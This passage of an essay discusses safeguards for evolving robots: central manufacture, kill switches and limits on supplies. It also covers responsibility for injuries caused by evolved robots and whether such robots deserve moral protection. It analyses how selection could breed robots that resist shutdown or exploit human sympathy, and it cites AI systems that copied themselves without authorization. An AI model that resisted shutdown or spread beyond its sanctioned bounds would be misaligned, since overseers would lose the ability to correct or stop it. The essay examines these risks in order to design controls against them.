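
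Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026) that testing behaviour alone can miss rare but catastrophic failures, and that the possible damage justifies precaution. Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm, as when opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from air pollution.

For robots, both sides have a point. Breeders can select for docility, but robot breeders usually don't. Eiben told Rijcken that researchers normally score robots on a single task, and that he would like them to score several at once. Safe behaviour around people could be one of these. As a precaution, requiring central manufacture now would give up almost nothing, because the few working fabricators are already central facilities.

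Central control is also more practical for robots than for software. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves to other computers without authorization. A program needs only a suitable computer to copy itself, while a new robot requires motors, batteries and somebody or something to assemble them. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone makes it measurable. A regulator could start by checking whether a population of robots can get a new robot built without a person's approval.

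### Can robots choose their mates if people control the births?

In the 2012 ideal, robots choose their own mates without a central program. The 2013 version of the *Triangle of Life* also allowed robots to be born without a central printer, from modules that join on their own. Eiben's later rule excludes this.

Robots can still choose mates under the rule because they reproduce in two steps. Combining two genotypes is a digital operation that can happen anywhere, while building the child requires a workshop. Research Outreach's *EvoSphere* (2022) describes Eiben's scheme, in which two robots combine their genotypes and pass the result to the birth clinic. The parents in the Robot Baby Project did much the same through a server.

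The production cap complicates this. A fabricator that takes 12 hours per robot can build two a day. If the robots agree on 20 matings a day, something has to choose which two genotypes to build, and that choice is a form of selection. A lottery would leave the robots' preferences mostly intact, but choosing the most promising genotypes would make the centre a breeder. Safety tests also select, as they should. Robots can therefore choose their partners under central manufacture, but selection can't be left entirely to them. Eiben can accept this, since the 2012 paper treated decentralized mating as optional.

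### A garden on Earth and a colony in space

The safeguards suit a breeding garden well. Alan Winfield of the Bristol team told Digital Trends in 2021 that the aim was literally to breed robots the way farmers breed animals. In a garden, people can watch the robots, remove bad ones and switch off the fabricator. The robots sent into the rainforest are copies of a finished design and do not reproduce. They could still have a dangerous flaw that the mock-up failed to reveal, but manufacturers of ordinary robots have that problem too.

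On another planet, each safeguard is weaker. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, which is fast enough to stop a fabricator but too slow to supervise a nursery, so machines would have to run the centre and test the newborns. Prediction would weaken most, because it requires a good model of the environment, and evolving robots would be sent because nobody has one. If the colony learned to make fabricators from local materials, there would no longer be a single centre to shut down.

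Limiting supplies may work better. According to ZME Science, Emma Hart, Eiben's collaborator in Edinburgh, recommends restricting the materials for new robots, along with a central facility and a human overseer with a kill switch. If every robot needed a processor, a colony that arrived with 1,000 and could not make more would never have more than 1,000 working robots. This gives Eiben a reason to prefer the version of his plan in which the factory brings a store of parts. A factory that made everything from soil and gases would last longer, but it would remove the limit. Ellery and Eiben note that withholding salt would not work on Mars, so engineers would have to find a different bottleneck for each planet.

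Distance offers some protection, since robots on an uninhabited planet can't hurt anyone. But Eiben wants them to prepare the planet for people, and the first settlers would meet a population of robots that had evolved for years without supervision.

### Would evolved robots protect themselves?

In VU Amsterdam's article on whether robots are taking over, Eiben says robots are not a threat to humanity, because they lack self-awareness and do not act out of self-preservation as people do. He adds that uncontrolled reproduction is a real risk, and presents the single birth clinic as his way of preventing a takeover.

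The first assurance is true of the robots in his laboratory, but not of the colony he proposes. Adult robots in the colony must survive to reproduce. Any inherited tendency that keeps a robot working longer, such as avoiding cliffs or returning to a charger, will become more common if it leads to more offspring, and this does not require the robot to be aware. Hendrycks gives the example of male lions that kill rivals' cubs, a behaviour that spreads because it leaves them with more young of their own. Even Boudry, who thinks present AI has no desires, accepts that evolution in the wild could produce an instinct for self-preservation, though perhaps only after millions of rounds of selection.

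Physical robots would take a very long time to get through that many rounds. Simple forms of self-protection could appear much sooner, and most would be welcome, such as avoiding cliffs. The dangerous form is resistance to being switched off, but selection favours that only if robots have fewer offspring because they are switched off. Since a computer can store a robot's genotype, breeders could let robots have offspring after shutdown, and avoiding shutdown would then bring no reproductive advantage. It would be safer to treat Eiben's assurance as a design requirement than as a description of what robots are like.

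### Superintelligence, and how others received the paper

The 2021 paper contrasts evolving robots with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Many people then considered superintelligence implausible or at least remote, so the co-authors could present evolving robots as the more believable danger. In 2026, experts disagree. Boudry reports that *AI 2027*, a scenario published by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, predicted either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. He doubts that a superintelligent AI would have drives of its own, and thinks the concept of superintelligence is confused. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on how great a threat AI poses, but argue that people should prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Given this disagreement, evolving robots no longer seem obviously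 more believable as a danger. The paper's main argument is unaffected, because it never depended on robots being clever.

Few writers have discussed the paper itself. In *Ethical dilemmas related to the robot evolution*, an article in a Polish management journal, Maternowska (2023) repeats the paper's three risks and three safeguards with approval and calls for more work on how to control robot evolution responsibly. Hart, who expressed support in 2022, was a member of the same robotics project. Iida and Brodbeck gave their reasons for calm six years before the paper appeared, and the 2026 dispute over evolvable AI is mainly about software. There seems to be no detailed rebuttal, probably more because few people work on evolving physical robots than because of any general agreement with the paper.

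## Who answers for evolved robots, and whether they deserve protection

Even good safeguards will sometimes let a dangerous robot through, and anyone it hurts will want to know who is responsible. As Andreas Matthias explained in *The responsibility gap* (2004), the operator is usually responsible for an ordinary machine that works as specified, and the manufacturer for one that doesn't. For example, we blame the person who lit a candle if it burns down a house, but we blame the company that made it if it explodes.

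Machines that learn disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagined a more advanced version of Sony's robot pet AIBO that discovers by trial and error that galloping saves battery power. One day it runs into a small child. The parents used it properly, and nobody programmed it to gallop. Since it is unjust to blame people for what they could not control, Matthias concluded that there may be nobody to blame, and called this a responsibility gap. Evolution widens this gap. An engineer who writes an evolutionary algorithm still decides which symbols a genotype can contain and what they mean, but loses even that control when the algorithm evolves whole programs.

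In *Killer robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) considered an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argued that blaming its programmers would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. We could blame the officer who sent it, as we would for a stray artillery shell, but this becomes less fair the more the weapon chooses its own targets. Blaming the machine makes no sense unless we can punish it. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

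Under both arguments, nobody can control the risk from a behaviour that nobody could predict. The pet's makers could not foresee the gallop, but they knew the pet would keep changing its gait in homes with children, and they could have limited its speed. Matthias concedes something similar in a footnote, saying that the manufacturer of a learning elevator may be responsible for selling it without proper warnings.

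Eiben and his co-authors point out that responsibility also includes a duty to prevent future harm. Unlike blame for past harm, this duty doesn't require that anyone did something wrong. People can assign it in advance to anyone who is able to act.

### What meaningful human control requires

To fill the gap, the co-authors turn to meaningful human control, an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

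The tracking condition requires a system to respond, across a range of circumstances, to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They mention a program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies in photographs but was really detecting snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. An evolved robot could fail in the same way. If it avoids people in the breeding garden only because they all wear orange vests, it may walk into a visitor in a grey coat.

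The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly blame them for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a gap that arises when programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon. Tracing also helps prevent harm, because a person who understands both has the knowledge and motive to step in.

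The 2021 paper adds a monitoring condition from Nyholm's book *Humans and Robots* (2020), which requires that people be able to follow how evolution is going. The co-authors conclude that their safeguards largely satisfy tracking, because people could count the robots, anticipate what they might become, and stop evolution if it went against human interests. The safeguards do not yet satisfy tracing, because nobody understands the evolutionary process well enough, though studying evolving robots might help.

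The verdict on tracking seems generous, given the weaknesses of prediction and the kill switch, while the one on tracing may be too strict. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require someone who knows the system's capabilities and possible effects, or is in a position to know them, but that person need not foresee each mutation. In a breeding garden, a supervisor who has tested a robot thoroughly and accepts the blame if it hurts someone could probably meet the condition, but it is hard to see who could meet it for a colony on another planet.

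### A tenth-generation robot injures someone

Suppose a company breeds robots to clear paths and leases them to a nature reserve. A robot from the tenth generation swings a leg and breaks a ranger's arm. The ranger could blame the engineer who wrote the rules for mutation, the operator of the reproduction centre, or the reserve.

The engineer has the weakest connection to the injury. The robot could have up to 512 ancestors in the first generation, and every later generation has added random changes. The 2021 paper leaves open how far designers are responsible for effects over several generations. But the engineer chose what mutation could produce, including whether it could produce a leg that swings hard enough to break an arm. The engineer should answer for the range of possible robots, though not for which one evolved.

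The operator is more responsible. Mutation is random, but the robot's body is known by the time the operator approves it. The operator could have examined the genotype and discarded it before the workshop built anything, or tested the finished robot. If the test never put a dummy within reach of the leg, that is ordinary negligence, and there is no responsibility gap. If the test was reasonable and the robot learned the dangerous movement weeks later, the operator is less to blame.

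The reserve would be at fault if it had ignored a rule about keeping people at a distance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that users also have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that its makers have a duty to make that check possible. If the reserve never received the test results, it could hardly have checked, and some of the blame would shift back to the company.

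Responsibility is hard to assign because each party has only part of the control. Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, lists several aspects of control, including understanding a thing, monitoring it, and being able to intervene or stop it. Here the engineer understands the system best, the operator monitors the population, and the ranger is closest to the off switch.

Good records would help. The company could log every genotype and the whole family tree, and the 2021 paper recommends a compulsory data recorder in each robot, like the black box in an aircraft. Investigators could find out when the long leg first appeared and which robots inherited it. They could rebuild the robot without that mutation and see whether it still lashed out. If the recorder had saved the controller, they could compare it with the one the robot was born with to learn whether the robot inherited the movement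 or learned it later.

The records could not show whether anyone should have known better. They might link the leg to a random mutation in the sixth generation, which nobody chose. The operator's test would have to be judged against what a careful operator would have tested, and a new industry has no settled standard for that. The controller may also be a neural network, and Matthias notes that people can only infer what such a network has learned from how it behaves.

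Records are more useful for preventing the next injury. The family tree shows which related robots carry the same mutation, so the operator can recall them. The operator has a duty to do this even if nobody was to blame for the first accident.

If everyone was careful, nobody is to blame for the ranger's broken arm. Insurance can still pay for the injury, and Matthias mentions insurance and taxation as ways societies already spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. The philosophers Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. A government could require the head of a robot company to do the same before opening a reproduction centre. The head of the company would then have a strong reason to be careful, and the ranger would have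 someone to turn to, but the head would still not be guilty of an accident that no reasonable precaution could have prevented.

We might also blame the robot itself. Sparrow argues that we can punish a machine only if it can suffer in such a way that we would feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Any robot we could blame could therefore also be mistreated.

### The case for protecting evolved robots

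Eiben and his co-authors give two reasons why a population of evolving robots might deserve some moral consideration, as a species does. First, the robots reproduce, which they call the crucial difference between life and non-life in biology. The robots also move and consume energy. Second, they have evolved, so they are not simply products of human design. If they are a form of life, shutting them down might be closer to killing than to switching off a machine. Nitschke and Eiben similarly argue that the robots in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* count as "chattel" rather than artificial life because they cannot reproduce.

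Eiben expects evolving robots to change what scientists mean by life. He told Rijcken that the criteria would come to depend more on what a thing does than on what it is made of. That seems reasonable for biology, but knowing that something is alive does not settle whether we have obligations to it. Bacteria reproduce and evolve, yet nobody wrongs them by taking antibiotics, and it is wrong to beat a mule even though mules are almost always sterile.

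The obvious difference is that a mule can feel pain. If moral status depends on sentience, the capacity to feel, then robots deserve protection for their own sake only if they are sentient. Eiben told Rijcken that he could not say whether robots will or could be conscious. The robots built so far give little reason to think they are conscious, since the parents in the Robot Baby Project could do little more than walk and exchange messages. A robot's evolutionary origin matters only indirectly. Evolution produced feeling in animals without anyone intending it and could conceivably do the same in robots, which is a good reason to look for signs of feeling but doesn't show that robots feel anything.

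A better argument for protecting the population applies even if the robots feel nothing. People try to save rare orchids, which feel nothing, partly because extinction is permanent. A lineage of robots that had evolved for hundreds of generations on another planet would also be unique, and biologists would want to study it. Unlike orchids, though, the robots could be rebuilt from data stored on a computer, so this argument supports keeping their genotypes and learned controllers more than keeping the robots running.

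### Feeling an obligation and having one

The 2021 paper predicts that people may come to feel obligations to evolved robots, as they do to whales, dogs and cats, but it does not say that people would actually have such obligations. It also warns that robots could evolve to exploit these feelings. People might give a robot extra energy, let it reproduce or leave it switched on because it had big eyes or moved in an endearing way. Those features would then spread, and people could end up with robots that were very good at seeming to deserve protection.

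This is a problem for judging robots by their behaviour, which the philosopher John Danaher (2020) defends in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*. Danaher argues that if a robot consistently behaves roughly like a being that has moral status, we should give it the same status. In a later paper, *What matters for moral status*, he explains that moral status depends on mental properties, and that behaviour is sufficient reason to believe in them. There is a good case for this, since we cannot feel a dog's pain either and judge that it is in pain largely by how it acts. Eiben gives a similar answer about consciousness, that whatever looks, walks and quacks like a duck is probably a duck, though he admits this is "the easy way out". His view that a robot can count as moral if it behaves morally is about how robots treat us, and does not tell us how to treat them.

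Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, replies that we should also consider how a robot came to be, what its designer intended, and how its make-up compares with human biology. No designer intends an evolved robot to whimper, but a record of how its ancestors were selected can serve a similar purpose. If whimpering robots got more repairs and so had more offspring, the whimper is weak evidence of pain. It would be better evidence if robots began to protect their damaged legs in a population that no person had watched or rewarded, although a simple circuit could produce the same behaviour.

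The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that people decide what robots are like, so they can and should avoid building robots to which they would have moral obligations. This advice is practical for an engineer who designs each robot, but one who breeds robots has less control over the result and might unintentionally create something that can suffer. People who want to ban robot evolution can therefore draw on Bryson's argument.

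They could add that breeding would be a cruel way to make anything that could suffer. The Triangle of Life recycles infant robots that fail their test, and Nitschke and Eiben describe a factory that would score each generation and then recycle all of it. Danaher thinks we may have duties about which kinds of robots we bring into existence, and a process that discards most of what it makes could hardly satisfy such duties. These concerns matter little for today's simple robots, but they are a reason to limit how complex robots' controllers can become, and to check for signs of feeling before raising the limit.

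### Protection and the power to stop them

The 2021 paper accepts that moral concern for robots could limit human control over them. How much depends on what people decide to protect. A ban on cruelty would barely reduce safety. A right not to be switched off would remove the simplest way of dealing with a dangerous robot already at work, and a right to reproduce would conflict with any limit on production. The paper also raises the possibility of protecting the evolutionary process itself, which could stop operators from discarding genotypes that fail a safety test.

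Nyholm later argued that self-control may be good in itself, but controlling another person is usually bad in itself. A robot that was a person, or represented one, would therefore present a dilemma, since it might be unsafe to leave it uncontrolled and wrong to control it completely. Nyholm doubts that robots will ever have humanlike minds, but complete control over a lifelike humanoid could still symbolize one person's control over another. Nyholm therefore recommends not building humanoids without a strong reason. Eiben's robot spiders, geckos and snakes look nothing like people, so the dilemma hardly applies to them. Nyholm also accepts that it can be good to control an animal, and animals are a closer comparison for the robots on a breeding farm.

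Killing robots is harder to justify than controlling them, but the "kill switch" would only prevent births. Switching off a working robot need not be like death either, if the operator saves its controller and memory and can restart it. Someone who believed that the robots mattered could therefore still agree to stop births first, then pause any dangerous robots, and destroy them only if pausing failed. We already accept that owners have duties to their dogs and that a court can still order a dangerous dog to be put down. The decision should probably not rest with the people who work with the robots every day, since they are the most likely to have grown fond of them.
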